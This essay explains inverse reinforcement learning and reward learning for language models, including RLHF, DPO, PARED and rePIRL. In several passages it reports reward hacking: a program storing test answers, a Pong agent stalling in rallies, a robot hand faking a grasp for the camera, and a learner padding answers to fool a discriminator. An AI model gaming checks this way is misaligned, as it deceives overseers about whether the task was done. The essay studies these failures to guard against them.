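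Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the question mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Some errors are harmless. For example, getting the amount of randomness wrong can simply rescale the reward. Errors in the discount or the transition probabilities are much more dangerous. In the lorry example, a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9 multiplied the inferred crash penalty by ten. Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

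That result shows what can happen, and results in practice are sometimes better. Taxi drivers surely don't think in terms of the exponential formula, yet it predicted their routes better than the alternatives did. But those predictions were for the same city and the same kind of trip as the training data, and nobody tested whether the inferred reward still worked after the roads had changed.

### A small error in a place the learner will find

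A reward that is almost perfect on the recorded data can still produce terrible behaviour. Suppose good driving earns 1 point per step, and a learned reward is correct on 9,999 of 10,000 recorded steps. On the remaining step, a car uses the hard shoulder to pass a queue. The true reward for that is −50, but the learned reward is +50. The average error is only 100/10,000, or 0.01 points per step. Yet a car trained on this reward will drive on the hard shoulder whenever it can, and each step it spends there will earn 51 fewer points of true reward than good driving.

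Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret (little lost return), but also that for any fixed level of error, the mismatch can occur on some realistic datasets. In the example, an average error under 0.0051 ensures that the hard shoulder's learned reward falls below 1, so it stops being attractive. If the hard shoulder appeared only once in a million steps, the average error would have to be a hundred times smaller to ensure this. A common precaution is to keep the learner close to a trusted policy, but Fluri and colleagues found that this doesn't remove the problem in general.

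Most inverse reinforcement learning methods can partly correct a wrong reward during training, because they keep comparing the learner's behaviour with the expert's. If the learner starts driving on the hard shoulder and the expert never did, the next round of training lowers the reward for doing so. This correction stops when training ends. Anyone who then optimises the finished reward harder, or in another environment, is relying on reward values that training never checked.

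### Driving and being driven

A reward that perfectly explains why someone drives as they do might still be the wrong one to give a car. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) studied this with a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* Participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also depended on the traffic situation.

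Some of the difference might be error, if people drive less carefully than they mean to. But people can also reasonably want a larger gap to the car ahead as passengers than as drivers, because a driver knows when they are about to brake and a passenger has to trust somebody else. In that case, the inferred reward would correctly describe what people want when they drive, but it would be the wrong reward for a car that drives them.

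Steinhardt and Evans discuss a harder case, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of imagined situations, yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Standard methods would get this wrong even with unlimited data on what he would do in every situation, because the theory fits the data. Steinhardt and Evans mention giving more weight to choices people make after careful thought, but say turning this into a practical and safe algorithm remains difficult.

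One could ask people to demonstrate how they would like a car to drive them, instead of recording their commute. But the simulator results suggest that people who misjudge their own style may also demonstrate more aggressive driving than they intend. Letting them ride in the resulting car and then adjust it may work better. Professional drivers could also give the demonstrations, though somebody would then have to decide which professionals drive the way passengers want.

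### Can the learner do better than the expert?

A learner that only matches the expert, which is all Abbeel and Ng guarantee, can't get more reward than the expert. Cloning has the same limit. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* acknowledges that a chess program trained on many strong players might slightly surpass them by combining their best play, though inventing new strategies would still require something like a reward.

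A learner can do better than the expert by optimising the inferred reward without copying the expert's mistakes. The driver with two routes takes A 27% of the time, although its reward is 1 unit lower than B's. A car that always took B would gain an average of 0.27 units per trip over the driver, equivalent to about 1.4 minutes at the rate inferred earlier.

This assumes that taking A is a mistake. Rawat and Rust explain that economists interpret the same formula differently. In their interpretation, the driver always chooses the better route but reacts to things the observer can't see, such as a traffic report or an errand on the way. If so, always taking B is about 0.31 units worse than what the driver does, or 1.7 minutes per trip. The recordings fit both interpretations equally well. Whether the car improves on the driver depends on why the driver took A on 27% of trips, and finding out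 requires better records, a conversation with the driver, or a way to measure the results directly.

Christiano therefore regards the model of the expert's mistakes as the main part of the problem, because it determines which parts of the behaviour the learner should ignore. When that model is roughly right, the gains can be large. In the portal experiment, each demonstrator knew only one of the 20 portals, but the learned reward came close to favouring the policy that handled all of them correctly. A program may also search further ahead or react faster than a person while pursuing the same goal.

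The further the learner departs from the expert's behaviour, the more it depends on rewards for situations no expert demonstrated, where its reward estimates are least reliable. In ordinary driving, the departures are small and someone can usually inspect the result. Christiano doubts the approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences well beyond what a simple model of error could cover.

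## How do language models learn when answers cannot be checked?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In Markov decision process terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the transitions are known exactly, because adding "is" to "The color of the sky" always produces the same next state. A language model can therefore practise writing as freely as a chess program practises chess, but for most tasks the reward is missing.

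### Proofs, programs and advice

Sun and van der Schaar note that mathematics and coding have rewards based on rules, while most other tasks do not. The tests that chess passes also separate these tasks:

| Test | Proof in a formal language | Program with software tests | Advice after a quarrel with a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Yes | Yes, for the behaviour tested | No |
| Checkable | Yes | Yes | No |
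| Visible | Yes | Mostly | No. The friend's side is missing |
| Single | Yes, it is valid or it isn't | Partly. Speed and readability count too | No. Honesty, kindness and tact all count |
| Shared | Yes | Mostly | Not entirely. The friend may disagree |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every line follows from the rules of logic. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Either can provide the reward for millions of attempts without anyone reading them.

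Even so, a wrong answer can pass a checker. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that just stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass, even if it can't sort any others. A proof checker is harder to exploit, but someone has to translate the theorem into formal language, and a mistake there can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes VARL, a method that adds a reward learned from demonstrations to a checkable one, partly to stop models from exploiting the checker.

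Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment that all three helped to run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents completed all the engineering without help. But the original authors reviewed the resulting papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money.

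Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, failed in much the same way. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used a larger sample of 135 follow-up papers by nine leading agents, and none met all three of its conditions. However, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store with one avoidable human intervention. That task was also long and messy, but it had a clear test of success, which was whether the app appeared in the store.

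These results are what one would expect if models improve fastest where a program can grade them. They don't prove that missing rewards cause the gap, because open-ended research differs from coding exercises in other ways, such as how long it takes to find out that an idea was bad.

### Showing, comparing and checking

Developers train language models on three main kinds of signal. One is demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who needs to email a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite answer that suggests an apology and a new deadline. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of such an answer, which is behaviour cloning with the log loss.

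Comparisons add a worse answer, such as telling the student that professors just have to deal with it. A person marks the better of the two, and a reward model learns to predict such choices. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single score *r*. For a prompt *x*, the standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer *y* to answer *y*′ is

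$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. This is the maximum entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from, and it has a similar ambiguity. Adding 10 points to every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can show only differences in reward.

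The language model then trains to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour *π*<sub>0</sub>. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a larger *β* means a stronger penalty. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and initially gives the better one 10% of the time, although it scores 2 points higher. With *β* at 1, training raises its share to 45%, and with *β* at 0.5 to 86%. The penalty limits how far the model can follow a mistaken reward, but it also limits how much it can gain from a correct one. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly.

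When answers can be checked, the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. As with the chess puzzles, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

Some rewards fall between these categories. If someone has a good reference answer but no program that can recognise other good answers, the reward can be the probability that the model produces the reference answer after its own reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model learns nothing from this probability when it is almost zero. It also considers using the logarithm of the probability as the reward. If better reasoning raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the probability grows by only 0.0009, while its logarithm grows by 2.3.

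### A backflip nobody could demonstrate

Learning from comparisons became prominent through *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Demonstrations were impractical because people find it hard to control a body so unlike their own, but they can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

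Their program ran three processes at once:

- The robot practised in a simulator and trained on the current estimate of the reward.
- A person compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The program chose pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed.
- The reward models trained to predict the person's choices, using the logistic formula. The program also assumed that the person answered at random 10% of the time, so that a single slip wouldn't count as strong evidence.

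After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot had learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a sum of terms for height and other measurements, with weights such as 0.3 and 0.05. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the handwritten reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. The researchers made the comparisons and judged the elegance themselves, so this is more a good illustration than a controlled test.

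"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tests its method on tasks with a known reward, which is hidden from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed.

The learned reward could also be wrong in ways that the system being trained exploited. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. OpenAI also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The person comparing the clips had misjudged what the hand was doing, so asking them for more comparisons from the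 same camera would not have helped. The researchers added lines to the picture to make depth easier to see.

### Inferring a reward from good answers

Someone has to compare answers to produce preference data, whereas good answers often already exist. Fine-tuning on those answers only trains the model to copy them. Inferring a reward from them would also let the model learn from its own answers.

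Wiliński and colleagues tested this with a method called PARED. It combines adversarial training with a short list of features, like the one Abbeel and Ng used for driving:

1. An expert answers a set of prompts. Here the expert was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children.
2. The learner answers the same prompts.
3. A program turns each answer into eight numbers. Another language model scores its helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, five numbers describe its mix of topics, and the last is its length.
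4. A discriminator trains to tell the expert's answers from the learner's. It is a logistic formula with 44 weights, covering the eight numbers, their squares and the product of each pair. Each audience has its own discriminator.
5. The learner trains by reinforcement learning, with log *D* as the reward, where *D* is the discriminator's probability that the expert wrote the answer. An answer with *D* at 50% earns −0.69 and one at 90% earns −0.11. There is also a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
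6. As the learner's answers change, the discriminator trains again on recent ones.

The experiment included a written reward that used some of the same measurements, namely the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The driving studies lacked this kind of comparison. The table shows how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, excluding ties.

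| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Inferred reward, without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then written reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

For both models, training with the inferred reward gave better results than fine-tuning alone, so the demonstrations contained something useful that fine-tuning had missed. But the inferred reward beat the written one on Qwen and lost to it on Gemma by a similar margin. Without fine-tuning, the two rewards were about equal on Qwen, at 72.1% and 72.4%. The written reward was untuned and gave both scores equal weight. The experiment therefore gives no general reason to prefer an inferred reward, even with the same AI scorer supplying the measurements.

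Inferring a reward seemed more useful when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations instead of 4,000, fine-tuning alone reached 57.9% on Qwen, while using the inferred reward reached 64.6% without fine-tuning and 65.5% with it.

The choice of features mattered at least as much as the method. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length as a feature, the version of Qwen trained without fine-tuning rose from 72.1% to 84.6%. They had also tried training the discriminator once and leaving it fixed, and this discriminator scored longer answers as more likely to be the expert's. Under its weights for children's answers, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens would by itself raise the estimated chance that it was the expert's from 50% to about 89%, ignoring interactions between length and the other features.

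The learner found this shortcut. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert's averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the learner's answer above the expert's in about 92% of pairs, but the judge preferred the learner to the original model only 58.1% of the time. When the discriminator kept training, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the judge preferred the learner to the original model 85.8% of the time.

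The reward was right on the recorded data but wrong in the situations the learner reached next, which is a familiar problem. Retraining corrected it here, and the researchers could see what had gone wrong because there were only 44 weights. A large neural network would have been much harder to inspect.

Despite the paper's title, no human wrote the demonstrations. An AI model also supplied the helpfulness scores, and another judged the results, so the experiment can't show how well the method captures what people want.

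### Scoring each step of a solution

A long solution to a maths problem usually gets a single score at the end. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used expert solutions to learn a reward for every token, which could show where a solution went wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expert solutions, four for each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems.

Each round of training works like this:

1. The learner writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the results.
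2. Correct solutions join the expert's as good examples. Incorrect ones serve as bad examples.
3. The reward model trains to give good examples a higher average score per token than bad ones. A bad example counts for more if its score is high compared with how likely the learner was to write it.
4. The learner trains on the checkable result plus a small multiple of the learned score, 0.05 for one model and 0.1 for the other.

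The weighting in step 3 comes from guided cost learning, the sampling method that extended maximum entropy inference to robots. Using the average score instead of the total is meant to make the reward harder to hack.

The figures below are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B maths | Qwen2.5-3B coding | Qwen3-4B maths | Qwen3-4B coding |
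|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Cloning the expert | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Checkable reward | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Cloning, then checkable reward | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Checkable plus learned reward (rePIRL) | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Cloning made both models worse, perhaps because small models struggled to imitate a much stronger one. The same expert solutions helped when used to learn a reward instead. rePIRL also had higher average scores than four other methods in the study, including two that learn step-by-step rewards without expert solutions.

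For Qwen2.5-3B, most of rePIRL's 1.8-point lead over the checkable reward in maths comes from one competition, AIME 2024. Without it, the lead is 0.5 points. The model trained with rePIRL scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, the same as the untrained model, while training on the checkable reward alone lowered the score to 3.3%. The results for Qwen3-4B are more convincing, since its lead in maths is still about 2.5 points without AIME 2024.

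Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on the learned score alone. This raised its result on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 13.6 points to about 59.6%, compared with 63.6% for the checkable reward alone. In another test, a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B trained with a finished reward model did about as well as one trained with a checkable reward, and it improved faster on problems it couldn't solve at first. But the reward model had learned to sort attempts into correct and incorrect ones from answers that a program had checked, so the method still depended on a checker. It isn't clear what would replace the checker in a method for essays.

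### Is judging easier than producing?

It is a little odd that learning a reward first helps, because a reward model learned from comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and neither can anything the language model writes during practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under ideal conditions, learning a reward and optimising it leads to the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly. The conditions are that the possible reward models correspond exactly to the possible policies and that training always finds the best fit.

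In their experiments, training a separate reward model did improve the results. They trained models to write summaries by two routes, starting from the same model and using the same human comparisons. One route applied DPO directly to the comparisons. The other used them to train a reward model, had the language model write 25 summaries of each text, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. The second route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, according to an AI judge.

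Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that judging a solution is easier than producing one. A learner can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it needs the right direction at every junction. If the true reward is simple, a few comparisons may be enough to find it, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward. Direct fitting has to search all policies, including many that no simple reward would favour. This is a modern version of the old claim that a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does.

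If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than producing. Two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and the gain from learning a reward fell to about one point. The second scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary, and there was no gain. Judging by that score would require knowing the reference for each text, and a model that knew the reference could write it out.

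They also tested rival explanations. For instance, nearly tripling the number of texts used for practice barely helped, which counts against the idea that practice simply adds useful data. But all of these experiments involved summaries, and they claim only that their explanation has the least evidence against it.

Judging a single chess move is about as hard as choosing one. Anyone who could score every legal move accurately could play perfectly by picking the highest score, so learning to score moves from an expert's choices offers no obvious shortcut. Over a whole game, recognising checkmate is far easier than achieving it, but the rules already supply that reward, so there is no need to learn it.

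A formal proof, like a whole game, is easy to judge once it is finished. Finding the proof may take years, but existing proof checkers can routinely verify each line. Judging whether a step in an unfinished proof is promising is harder, as it is for a single chess move, because it depends on how the proof might end. That is a question of value rather than reward. This is a reason to expect step-by-step scores like rePIRL's to be harder to learn than a verdict on a finished solution.

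Readers can often tell that an essay's argument is dull or confused without being able to write a better one. The failed research papers provide some evidence for this. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Recognising a weak paper was easier here than writing a strong one, and no program could have checked the result. Learning a reward therefore seems better suited to essays than to moves or proofs.

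An essay's length, headings and confident tone are easy to judge, but checking whether its claims are true can take as much research as writing the essay did. A simple reward learned from good essays may therefore depend mostly on style.

A discriminator is especially prone to this because its task is to work out who wrote an answer. If the expert always uses bullet points and the learner never does, the discriminator can tell them apart by bullet points alone. Wiliński and colleagues describe an earlier method, Inverse-RLignment, that tries to avoid this by comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, instead of comparing them with the expert's. PARED limits the discriminator to eight features, none of which directly measures whether an answer is true. If a false answer and a true one have the same topics, length, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, they get the same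 reward, and retraining cannot change that.
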